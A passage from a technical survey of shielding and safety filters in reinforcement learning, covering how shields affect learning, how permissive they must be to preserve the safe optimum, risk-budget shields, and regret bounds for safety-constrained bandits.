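Three algorithms that discouraged violations without a shield never achieved a positive average return on the moving tasks, because they learned to stay away from both the obstacles and the goal. They sometimes did better on the fixed tasks. With an obstacle between the start and the goal, two of them had returns of 33.0 and 34.1, compared with 20.2 for the dynamic shield, but they averaged 0.9 and 6.4 safety violations per episode.

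### What the algorithm learns from a replaced action

After an override, the learning algorithm has to attribute the reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the learner proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes, and the reward is 0. If the algorithm credits the 0 to accelerating, it learns what happens when it proposes to accelerate under this shield, but not what accelerating itself does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends crediting the executed action. The estimate for braking is then correct, but the algorithm gets no evidence about accelerating and may keep proposing it. One way to discourage this is to record a penalty for the rejected action, as Banerjee and colleagues do.

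When actions are continuous, a shield often projects the learner's proposed action onto the set of safe actions, replacing it with the closest safe one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, showed that policy gradient algorithms then need a correction. These algorithms adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the policy's value. They find that direction by multiplying the rate at which the action changes with the parameters by the rate at which the value changes with the action. If the first rate refers to the proposed action and the second to the executed one, the result can point the wrong way.

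Take a robot whose policy has a single parameter θ and proposes a forward speed of θ and a rightward speed of −θ. At θ = 1.5 it proposes (1.5, −1.5), and a shield that limits the forward speed to 1 executes (1, −1.5). Suppose the value rises by 2 per unit of forward speed and by 1 per unit of rightward speed. The uncorrected calculation gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, so the algorithm increases θ. But the shield holds the forward speed at 1, so a larger θ only makes the robot move left faster. The true rate of change is 2 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1, so the algorithm should reduce θ.

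Gros and colleagues correct the policy's gradient by projecting it onto the null space of the safety constraints, meaning the directions in which the executed action can still move. In the example, this removes the forward component and keeps the sideways one. The corrected gradient is unbiased, but it is zero if the constraints leave the executed action no room to move in any direction. Learning can then stall, because the learner gets no signal that would bring its proposals back into the safe set.

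### Training with the shield or adding it afterwards

Designers can avoid these complications by training without a shield, for instance in a simulator, and adding one before deployment. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) call this post-shielding in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* and compare it with pre-shielding throughout training. In Alshiekh and colleagues' usage, however, a post-shield may also be active during training.

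In one of their tasks, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. They trained a policy without a shield for 12,000 episodes and then added a shield that replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one. They also tried three other replacement rules, which they optimised for another 4,000 episodes:

| Shield | Cost | Change in cost | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
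| Added later, random safe action | 11,371 | – | 13.50 |
| Added later, fewest interventions | 11,791 | +3.7% | 11.43 |
| Added later, lowest cost | 10,768 | −5.3% | 17.43 |
| Added later, learner's preferred safe action | 11,493 | +1.1% | 14.55 |
| Active during training | 6,912 | −39.2% | – |

(Brorholt and colleagues print the 1.1% with a minus sign, but the costs show an increase.) A better replacement rule changed the cost by about 5% at most, while training with the shield cut it by 39.2%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the shield may rely on behaviour that the shield forbids, so each intervention disrupts its plan. The rule with the lowest cost also had the most interventions, so fewer interventions do not imply a lower cost. Pre-shielding also tended to do better in their other four tasks.

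Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) found a less consistent advantage in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. With a simple learner that based its decisions on the distance to the next apple, the agent trained with a shield won 96 of 100 test games and the agent trained without one won 54. Both agents had the shield during these test games. With a neural network and a different map and reward, the agent trained with a shield won 906 of 1,000 games and the agent trained without one won 913, a difference that chance could easily explain.

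One possible reason is that the neural network could learn from its own losses to avoid collisions, so the shield rarely had to disrupt its play. The simple learner had no information about the other snake's position. In the car-following task, the penalty for a crash during training was 10, compared with a total cost of over 10,000, so training did little to make the unshielded policy keep the distance that the shield would later enforce.

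Later work mostly supports training with the shield. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) ran simulated and real experiments with a small quadcopter and found that controllers perform better when they learn to account for the filter during training. Oh and colleagues (2025) found that a sufficiently permissive filter did not lower final performance.

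### Faster learning and unfinished tasks

A shield can speed up learning by preventing failures that would end episodes early. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested this in six grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its situation and rewards are rare. In a maze with traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it found the reward often enough to learn from it.

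A shield has less effect when failures are not the main obstacle. In another of the six tasks, the agent has to reach an exit while a faster robot pursues it. A random policy reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one, and the shield improved the trained agent only marginally. Carr and colleagues note that this shield often did not restrict the agent and that many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway.

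Shielded agents also learned faster in more recent experiments. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a delivery drone that must avoid a second drone. Agents with and without a shield eventually earned similar rewards, but the shielded agent needed a fraction of the training time. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent never learned to evade a patrolling opponent and its reward stayed low, while the shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably. In a second task, with slippery ground next to lava, the unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Both studies used pre-shielding, so they do not test whether replacing actions would have slowed learning.

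In Carr and colleagues' Refuel task, the shield can prevent the agent from finishing. A rover must cross a grid with limited fuel and can recharge at stations. Its movements are uncertain, and the shield sends it back to recharge before it risks being stranded. If episodes last only about 13 steps, the shielded rover never reaches the goal, while an unshielded rover often gets there by risking an empty tank. In longer episodes, the shielded rover can keep trying until its movements turn out favourably, and it learns the best policy.

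The shield in this task guarantees that an agent that keeps trying all permitted actions will eventually reach the goal, but it doesn't limit the number of steps. Since the faster policy sometimes runs out of fuel, much of the loss in short episodes comes from the safety requirement itself, and a better replacement action would not recover it.

### Removing the shield after training

A learner that never experiences the consequences of unsafe actions may not learn to avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues tested this by running their trained Snake agents for 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it. During training, two of the agents received a penalty of −100 for every action the shield blocked. One trained with a strict shield, which blocked actions with a collision risk above 1%, and the other with a lenient shield, which allowed a risk of up to 50%.

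| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 919 | 776 |
| Lenient shield, penalty | 925 | 741 |

All four agents did about equally well with the shield, but without it, the agent that had trained unshielded won most often. The shielded agents had earned more reward than that agent during training, so high reward under a shield is weak evidence that a policy is safe on its own. Without a penalty, a blocked action has no bad consequences in the training data, so the agent may treat it as a safe alternative. Adding a penalty helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty applies to actions that could lead to a collision later, which may teach the agent what to avoid less clearly than an actual collision does.

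Carr and colleagues got better results by letting the agent keep learning after the shield was gone. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes and counted safety violations, averaged over their six tasks. Agents that never had a shield committed 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards. When the shield was active for the first 1,000 episodes and then switched off at once, the numbers fell to 1,867 and 502. When the probability of applying the shield declined gradually from 1 to 0, they fell to 27 and 5. The number during training was low partly because the shield still gave some protection while it was being phased out.

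The two studies are compatible, because Könighofer and colleagues tested fixed policies, which could not adapt. But even removing a shield gradually exposes the agent to some failures, so it suits only cases where designers can tolerate them. Carr and colleagues are concerned with shields that are too strict, for example because they forbid states that are undesirable but not dangerous.

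## How permissive a shield must be to preserve the safe optimum

A shield has no conservatism gap if it lets the learner carry out the best safe policy, even if it blocks many other safe policies. In the route example, a shield that permitted only the bridge would lose no reward in the long run. But designers rarely know the best safe policy in advance, so the natural approach is to permit as many safe policies as possible. A single shield can permit every safe policy and block every unsafe one if failure must never happen, but not if the designers accept some probability of failure.

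### When failure must never happen

Oh and colleagues study a shield they call a perfect filter, which executes safe actions unchanged and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in the largest safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure with certainty.

An agent behind a perfect filter provably never fails during training, whatever algorithm it learns with. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges behind the filter. If the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best value reachable behind the filter, that policy is also within ε of the safe optimum, provided the filter stays on after training. These guarantees assume that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

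The proof first shows that the policies that never fail, from any starting point in the safe set, are exactly those that take only safe actions. Such policies never leave the set. Outside it, every policy has some chance of failing. A policy that sometimes takes an unsafe action may leave the set, and therefore has a probability of failure above zero.

The second step compares two equations. The safe optimum satisfies

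V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the reward and s′ is the next state. Behind the filter φ, the learner may propose any action, and the environment executes φ(s, a) instead:

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so both maxima are over the same set of actions. The equations are therefore identical, and with γ below 1 they have only one solution.

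Suppose that in some state braking is worth 2, holding the speed is worth 5 and accelerating is worth 9, but accelerating is unsafe. The best safe action is then worth 5. If the filter replaces accelerating with braking, proposing the three actions is worth 2, 5 and 2, so the maximum is still 5. If it replaces accelerating with holding the speed, the values are 2, 5 and 5. The maximum is still 5, but proposing to accelerate is now worth as much as proposing to hold the speed. The learner's final policy may therefore propose the unsafe action, so the filter has to stay on.

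The theorem carries over the underlying algorithm's convergence guarantee and the conditions for it, such as sufficient exploration of the states and actions behind the filter. It does not bound how long learning takes, and Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work.

### What a smaller safe set costs

The same proof applies to a filter that certifies only part of the largest safe set. Suppose the agent can remain in the certified part with certainty, and the filter permits exactly the actions that keep it there. Then the best value achievable under the filter is the best value of any policy that never leaves the certified part. Enlarging that part therefore never widens the conservatism gap.

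For example, suppose a car on a test track earns a reward of one tenth of its speed in m/s at every step, and the highest safe speed is 10 m/s. With γ = 0.99, driving at 10 m/s has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the filter certifies speeds only up to 8 m/s, the best value is 80 and the gap is 20. Certifying speeds up to 9 m/s would halve the gap. But if fuel costs made 7 m/s the most rewarding speed, the 8 m/s filter would leave no gap, even though it blocks every safe speed above 8 m/s.

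The theorem appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. In the abstract, Oh and colleagues state the result for a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but the theorem assumes a perfect one. As the example shows, a less permissive filter can also be enough. It preserves the safe optimum if at least one optimal safe policy stays within the certified part, but checking this requires knowing such a policy.

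### Tests with approximate filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. Both tasks use a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed goal without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle inside a square wall.

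The tasks have 72 and 40 observed variables, and computing the largest safe set exactly is impractical beyond about six variables. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state is, together with a backup policy. One filter used only the network's estimate. The other, a rollout filter, worked like Bastani's model predictive shielding. It simulated the backup policy for up to 100 steps and certified a state only if that particular policy could bring the car almost to a stop.

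The experiments compared the filters with two methods that had no filter. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which also trained the policies behind the filters, ended an episode at the first violation. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) treated safety as a limit on expected cost. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| | Goal | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Violations, rollout filter | None | None |
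| Violations, network filter | Some, but fewer than SAC and CPO | Some, but fewer than SAC and CPO |
| Return, rollout filter | About the same as SAC | Clearly higher than SAC |
| Return, network filter | About the same as SAC | About the same as SAC |
| Return, CPO | Much lower at first, the same after longer training | Very low at first, about the same as SAC after longer training |

The rollout filter also made learning faster on Circle, where an unshielded car often hits the wall while trying to go fast. The effect was smaller on Goal, where the shortest path is often safe.

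Like the SAILR experiments, these do not compare the filter with the safe optimum, and unfiltered SAC is a poor substitute for it. Every policy the car could carry out behind the rollout filter was also available to unfiltered SAC, so unfiltered SAC's lower return on Circle means it had not found the best policy, even though its learning curve had levelled off. A filter can match or beat such a baseline and still fall short of the safe optimum.

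The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. Training the backup policy and the safety estimates beforehand took another 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal policy needed. For the network filter, Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of return and violations. A designer who had to fix the threshold in advance might get worse results.

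### Why no shield can permit every policy within a failure limit

The perfect filter is useful only if the safe set is not empty. Otherwise, the operator has to accept a probability of failure up to some limit. Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within that limit, which Heck and colleagues call strong safety, and leave unchanged every policy that already respects it, which they call strong permissiveness. An ordinary shield has both properties when the limit is zero. They prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

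Their example can be pictured as a robot that enters one of two rooms, left or right, with equal probability. In either room, it can leave at once, which is safe, or fetch an object, which always wrecks it. The five states are the start, the two rooms, safety and failure. The operator accepts failure in at most half of all missions.

A policy that fetches the object only in the left room fails half the time, which is within the limit, so a strongly permissive shield must allow fetching there. A policy that fetches only in the right room also respects the limit, so the shield must allow fetching there too. But the shield then also allows a policy that fetches in both rooms, and that policy fails every time.

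Remembering earlier steps does not help the shield, because the robot enters only one room in any mission, and its behaviour there does not show what it would have done in the other. The limit applies to the average over all possible missions, but the shield has to decide using information from a single mission.

The argument also works for stricter limits. Suppose the limit is 5%, 2.5% of missions fail immediately whatever the robot does, the robot enters each room in another 2.5%, and the remaining 92.5% end safely. Fetching in one room brings the failure probability to exactly 5%, and fetching in both brings it to 7.5%.

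### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep one and weaken the other. An optimistic shield calculates the overall failure probability as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise, and allows a choice if that probability is within the limit. A pessimistic shield applies the same test as if the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in those situations.

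Suppose an agent makes a three-stage journey with a failure limit of 20%. On each of the first two stages, it chooses between a risk-free action and one with a 10% risk. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. The agent proposes to toss a coin between the two actions on the first stage. If it then took the safe action on the second stage, the overall failure probability would be 14.5%, so the optimistic shield allows the proposal. If it took the risky action instead, the probability would be about 23%, so the pessimistic shield requires the safe action on the first stage. After that, even the worst continuation has a risk of only 19%, so the pessimistic shield allows any choice on the second stage.

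The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but it may let through policies that exceed it. The pessimistic shield always enforces the limit, but it may block good policies. Heck and colleagues therefore define a third type, the saturated shield, which enforces the limit and cannot allow any more policies without breaking the limit. They prove that at least one exists for every MDP in which some policy respects the limit. There are usually many.

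The choice between saturated shields can greatly affect reward. Suppose the object in the left room is worth 10, the one in the right room is worth 2, and leaving at once earns nothing. The safe optimum is to fetch only in the left room, for an average reward of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

| Shield | Fetching in the left room | Fetching in the right room | Highest failure probability | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
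| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0% | 0 |
| Saturated, favours left | Allowed | Blocked | 50% | 5 |
| Saturated, even split | With probability up to 0.5 | With probability up to 0.5 | 50% | 3 |
| Saturated, favours right | Blocked | Allowed | 50% | 1 |
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 100% | 6 |

All three saturated shields are as permissive as they can be, yet their conservatism gaps are 0, 2 and 4. The optimistic shield's reward of 6 exceeds the safe optimum only because the policy that achieves it breaks the limit. Heck and colleagues' proofs imply that each policy within the limit is allowed by at least one saturated shield. At least one saturated shield must therefore preserve the safe optimum, but designers cannot tell which without knowing the rewards.

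### Building a saturated shield from data

Heck and colleagues build their shields from a log of the agent's choices. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then consider the logged choices one at a time. For each choice, they calculate the failure probability of the worst policy the shield would allow if it also permitted that choice. They permit the choice only if this probability is within the limit. The finished shield permits exactly the same logged choices as some saturated shield.

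The order of the log affects the result. If fetching in the right room comes first, the shield permits it and then cannot allow any risk in the left room. In the example above, this order would reduce the best average reward from 5 to 1.

An online version starts without a log and learns from the agent's proposals as they arrive. It blocks a new risky choice at first and, if it fits within the limit, allows it from the next episode onwards. Updating the shield after every step instead would void the guarantee, because whichever room the robot entered, the shield would not yet have given any permission for the other room and would allow the robot to fetch the object.

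Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a small corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. They used three types of agent and three failure limits per task. The table shows how many of a reward-seeking agent's choices the shields allowed over the first 50 steps with a 20% failure limit. The per-step shield compares each action's added risk with a fixed allowance and does not track the total.

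| Task | Failure probability without a shield | Allowed by safest-action shield | Allowed by per-step shield | Allowed by online shield | Allowed by shield built from log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 100% (over the limit) | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Small drone task | 24.0% | 20.7% | 100% (over the limit) | 53.8% | 65.6% |
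| Large drone task | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

The per-step shield allowed every action in two tasks, and the failure probability stayed above the limit in both. In the large drone task, it permitted more than the new shields and kept the failure probability at 13.9%. But that result depended on the agent and the limit. With a 5% limit and an agent that moved at random, the failure probability in the same task reached 10.1% under the same shield.

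In the corridor, the agent respected the limit even without a shield, but the shield built from its log still blocked 3.2% of its choices. The shield has to enforce the limit for every possible agent, including one that behaves worse in situations this agent handles safely.

The benefit shrinks when the limit is tight. In the small drone task, the shield built from the log allowed 25.9% of choices under a 5% limit and 21.8% under a 1% limit, compared with 20.7% for the safest-action shield. With the random agent, it did no better than the safest-action shield in this task under any of the limits, because its permissions apply to exact histories, which a random agent is unlikely to repeat. A simplified version that used only the current state did better there, allowing 81.2% of choices under a 20% limit instead of 72.2%, but it was often much stricter with the other agents. The pessimistic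 shield was also overly conservative in these tests.

The shields need a complete model of the environment, but they were practical to run. Even the online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second, and none of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases, a log of 40,000 steps was enough to bring the share of allowed choices close to its maximum.

The results measure permissiveness, not reward. A shield that allows 97% of an agent's choices may still block the few that matter most for reward, so these figures don't determine the conservatism gap.

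### Letting the learner decide where to take risks

Designers do not have to choose a saturated shield if the learner can decide how to distribute the permitted risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a risk budget q to the state. This budget is an upper limit on the probability of failure from now on, and it starts at the overall limit p. With each action, the learner also chooses the budget for every possible next state.

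The shield imposes two rules on these decisions. The budget of each possible next state must be at least β(s′), the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from that state. The average of the next budgets must also not exceed the current one:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q(s)

If the agent randomises between actions, the left side is an average over the actions as well.

Together, these rules cap the probability of ever failing at p. A failure state has β = 1, so the agent must enter it with a budget of 1. The average budget is therefore always at least the probability that the agent has failed, and it starts at p and never rises. The cap holds for every policy in the enlarged MDP, including those the agent tries early in training.

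In the room example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5 and has an equal chance of entering either room. It can assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, the reverse, or 0.5 to each, but not 1 to both. With a budget of 1 it may fetch the room's object, and with 0 it must leave. The learner can try these divisions, discover that the left object is worth more, and reach the safe optimum of 5.

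Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy in the enlarged MDP achieves the safe optimum under the following conditions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions.
- The designers know all transition probabilities that matter for safety. They do not need to know the rewards.
- They know the minimum failure probabilities β exactly.

The benchmark includes policies that depend on the past. These can be better than any policy that depends only on the current state, because the reward is discounted and the failure probability is not. The agent needs to remember only the budget.

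In practice, designers use an approximate upper bound on β, since an underestimate could break the safety guarantee. The best value under the shield approaches the safe optimum as the bound tightens, provided some policy has a failure probability strictly below p. This Slater condition ensures that small errors in β do not use up the whole margin between the safest policy's failure probability and p. If the safest policy fails 5% of the time and p is also 5%, an estimate of 5.1% makes the shield reject every policy. The theorem does not specify how quickly the best value under the shield approaches the safe optimum.

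### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

To preserve the safe optimum, a shield only has to allow one policy that achieves it. This is a weaker requirement than strong permissiveness, under which the shield must leave every policy within the limit unchanged. In the room example, the saturated shield that favours the left room meets the weaker requirement. It blocks the policy that fetches only in the right room, but that policy earns 1, less than the optimum of 5.

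A risk-budget shield meets the weaker requirement without knowing the rewards because the agent gives it more information. The shields in Heck and colleagues' theorem receive only the history of the current episode and the agent's next choice. A risk-budget shield also receives the budgets, which the agent must commit to before it is randomly assigned a room. To fetch in both rooms, a robot would have to request a budget of 1 for each, and the shield would reject that request at the start.

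The additional decisions make the learning problem larger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on a media-streaming problem, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, with failure limits between 0.1% and 5%. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. In the grid worlds, its average reward was at or near the maximum of 1, so any conservatism gap there must be very small.

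The shielded agent generally learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded PPO agent. It learned much more slowly in two grid worlds with lava, where the unshielded agent could take the direct path but the shielded one had to find a bridge or a way around. Still, the shielded agent never needed more than 100,000 steps. Two algorithms that treated safety as a cost constraint seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward in every task. Goodall and Belardinelli's results with ProbShield, reported earlier, show that the larger action space can also reduce the final reward.

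### Risk budgets without a model

*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the idea to environments with unknown transition probabilities. It limits the expected total cost of a CMDP and replaces the exact minimum risk with a learned estimate of the lowest achievable cost, called the cost critic. If the agent's proposal would exceed the budget, the shield mixes it with a backup action. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the proposal requires 0.8 and the backup action requires 0.2. The shield then follows each with probability one half, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

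Reaching the safe optimum can require mixing actions at random. *PROSH*, the full version of the paper (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), gives an example with a cost limit of 0.5 in which the best safe policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. A shield that considers each action separately would block the higher-cost action and lose its reward.

The guarantees depend on Δ, the largest error of the cost critic. If the agent starts with a budget of x₀, at least as large as the critic's estimate of the minimum cost, its expected cost is at most

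x₀ + 2Δ/(1−γ)

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.01, the second term is 2. To guarantee a cost of at most 10, the designers would have to start the agent with a budget of 8. Early in training, when the critic may be far off, the bound can be too loose to be useful.

The optimality result applies only to deterministic environments. It guarantees that some shielded policy achieves at least as much reward as the safe optimum and exceeds the cost limit by at most 4Δ/(1−γ). In the same numerical example, the cost could be as high as 14 when the limit is 10. The excess shrinks to zero as the critic becomes exact.

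ProSh can reduce the agent's reward when the next state depends on chance, as the room example shows. It gives each possible next state that state's estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus, so the agent cannot divide its budget freely among them. If wrecking the robot costs 1 and the limit is 0.5, both rooms receive a budget of 0.5, and the robot can fetch the object half the time in each. Its average reward is 3 instead of 5, even with a perfect critic. The paper's full version suggests that a learned measure of where risk is most worthwhile could guide the division.

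Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds. ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training in two tasks that restricted a simulated robot's speed, and after the first few steps in two tasks about driving in a circle. It did so less reliably in two navigation tasks with hazards, where it also received less reward than two less safe algorithms. A rival method was safe in both navigation tasks but received almost no reward. In one of the speed tasks, it was safe and received more reward than ProSh.

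### Shields for goals the agent must keep reaching

Under some requirements, something good must eventually happen, such as a robot returning to its charging station again and again. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for such goals, expressed in temporal logic, which describes how events must follow one another. The shield adjusts the action probabilities of a finished policy. Each time the robot passes up an opportunity to move towards the goal, the shield makes the required action more likely next time. A parameter controls how strongly the shield does this, and operators can change it while the robot is running.

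For discounted reward, Anand and colleagues prove that if the robot can meet its goal from every state, a sufficiently weak pressure keeps the loss below any chosen ε while the robot still meets the goal. The loss can be this small because the shield can postpone the obligation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trip to the charging station that would reduce the starting value by 10 if made immediately reduces it by only about 0.5 if made after 300 steps.

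For average reward, the robot must make the trips rare rather than just postpone one, because later steps count as much as earlier ones. It must also be able to return to its high-reward work after each trip, so the theorem adds the requirement that every state be reachable from every other. The theorem covers goals of visiting certain states infinitely often, and Anand and colleagues extend it to more complex goals under a further condition.

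These results compare the shielded policy with the original one, so they do not remove the performance loss from avoiding failure. If the goal cannot be reached from some states, Anand and colleagues suggest training the policy behind a conventional safety shield that keeps it away from those states, but any conservatism gap of that first shield would remain.

The method was tested on 383 randomly generated grid worlds, with 100,000 steps in each. Under stronger pressure, the robot visited the goal area more often and earned a lower average reward. The reward fell faster when the goal area was far from the rewarding cells, because the robot then spent more of its time travelling.

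## Regret in bandit problems with safety constraints

Most of the shields described so far rely on a model of the environment or on estimates made before training. A learner that has neither must find out which actions are safe by trying them, while respecting the constraint. The resulting loss of reward is clearest in bandit problems because they have no states.

Suppose a clinic treats one patient per round with one of K treatments. Each treatment has an unknown average benefit (the reward) and an unknown average level of side effects (the cost), both between 0 and 1. An established treatment serves as the baseline, with known reward r₀ and cost c₀. In each round, the clinic assigns a probability to every treatment and draws one at random using those probabilities. The expected cost under these probabilities must never exceed a threshold τ, so the baseline leaves an initial margin of d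 = τ − c₀.

The best safe policy may mix treatments. Let τ be 0.5, and suppose the baseline has a reward of 0.3 and a cost of 0.4, while a new treatment has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8. The best safe policy then gives the new treatment to a quarter of the patients and the baseline to the rest, for an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.45.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

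Without a constraint, a bandit learner can rely on optimism. It keeps a plausible range for each treatment's reward and picks the treatment whose range has the highest upper end. If the treatment disappoints, the new data narrow its range and the learner moves on. The same optimism about costs would lead the learner to try treatments that may well be harmful. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, therefore combine optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. In each round, their algorithm chooses the probabilities πₐ that

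maximise Σ πₐ(r̂ₐ + gβₐ) subject to Σ πₐ(ĉₐ + βₐ) ≤ τ

Here r̂ₐ and ĉₐ are the average reward and cost observed for treatment a, and βₐ is the uncertainty about them, which shrinks as 1/√n after n trials. The algorithm uses the upper end of the uncertainty range for both reward and cost. Every mixture it picks is safe as long as no true cost exceeds its upper estimate, which holds in all rounds with high probability. The best mixture never needs more than two treatments, so the calculation is quick.

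The multiplier g is needed because pessimism can rule out the safe optimum. The usual proof for optimistic learners requires the learner's estimate of its chosen option to be at least as high as the best option's true value. Regret in a round is then at most the amount by which the learner overestimates its choice. This argument fails if the learner isn't allowed to choose the best option. Pacchiano and colleagues repair it by increasing the reward bonus until the learner's estimate for some permitted mixture of the baseline and the safe optimum is at least as high as the safe optimum's true value.

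The inflation makes the learner overrate its choices by more, and the regret bound grows with g. In the 2020 paper, g = 1 + 2/d, which is 21 for a margin d of 0.1. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) reduced g to 1 + 2(1−r₀)/d. With the same margin, g is 15 if the baseline's reward r₀ is 0.3 and 3 if it is 0.9, because a learner loses little reward by falling back on a good baseline.

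### The mixing rule and the factor 1/d

The mixing rule from the first section shows where the dependence on the margin comes from. If the upper estimate w of a candidate treatment's cost exceeds τ, the learner plays the baseline with probability

λ = (w − τ)/(w − c₀)

If the threshold is 0.5, the baseline cost is 0.4 and the upper estimate w of the candidate's cost is 0.8, then λ = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the learner can explore the candidate in only a quarter of the rounds. Before the learner has any data, w is 1, the highest possible cost, and it can explore in one round out of six.

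If the candidate's true cost is 0.8, this caution adds no regret, because the mixture is the safe optimum from the example above. If the true cost is 0.5, the safe optimum is to give the candidate to everyone, and three quarters of the rounds are wasted until the estimate improves.

Zuo and Stradi rearrange the mixing rule to bound this waste. In the bandit case, it becomes

λ · d = (1 − λ) · (w − τ)

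The left side is the slack from the baseline rounds, and the right side is the excess cost that the exploring rounds might incur. There are on average (w − τ)/d baseline rounds for each exploring round, or three in the example. If the margin were 0.01 instead of 0.1, there would be thirty.

The excess w − τ shrinks as the learner collects data. Suppose the candidate's true cost is 0.5 and the upper estimate is too high by 0.3/√n after n trials. The number of baseline rounds that accompany N exploring rounds is then

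(0.3/d) · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N) ≈ 0.6√N/d

For 10,000 exploring rounds, the mixing rule needs about 600 baseline rounds if the margin d is 0.1 and about 6,000 if it is 0.01. Each baseline round adds the difference in reward between the candidate and the baseline to the regret, so regret grows in proportion to √T/d. The rule thus acts like a shield that loosens at the rate 1/√t, the slowest rate that keeps regret of order √T.

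If the candidate is comfortably safe, with a true cost of 0.4, the upper estimate falls to the threshold after nine trials, and the learner needs only about five baseline rounds in total. Most of the regret from caution therefore comes from treatments whose true cost is at or very near the threshold.

### Upper and lower bounds

The 2020 algorithm has a regret bound of order √(KT)/d, and the later analysis improves this to (1 + (1−r₀)/d)·√(KT), both up to logarithmic factors. If the learner does not know the baseline's reward and cost, it can estimate them by first playing only the baseline. When the margin is small, this adds regret of order (1−r₀)/d², again up to a logarithmic factor. In simulations with four treatments, Pacchiano and colleagues lowered the threshold towards the baseline's cost in steps. Regret rose with each step, and the algorithm still satisfied the constraint.

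Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of √((K−1)T)/27 and (1−r₀)/(21d²), when T is large enough. With two treatments, r₀ = 0.5 and d = 0.01, the second expression is about 238 and applies from roughly 220,000 rounds. The first is about 17 at that point and exceeds the second only after about 41 million rounds. If the margin d is as small as 1/√T, the lower bound grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average performance approaches the safe optimum.

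For a fixed margin and a very long run, however, this lower bound is only of order √(KT), while the upper bound is up to 1/d times as large. The two results therefore do not determine whether the √T term must grow as the margin shrinks.

Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025) show in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* that it does in a harder version of the problem. Their learner receives losses instead of rewards, and an adversary may change the losses from round to round, while the average costs stay fixed. (Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if an adversary controlled the costs as well, no algorithm could keep both regret and total violation from growing in proportion to T.) The 2025 paper's algorithm also mixes its preferred strategy with a known safe one.

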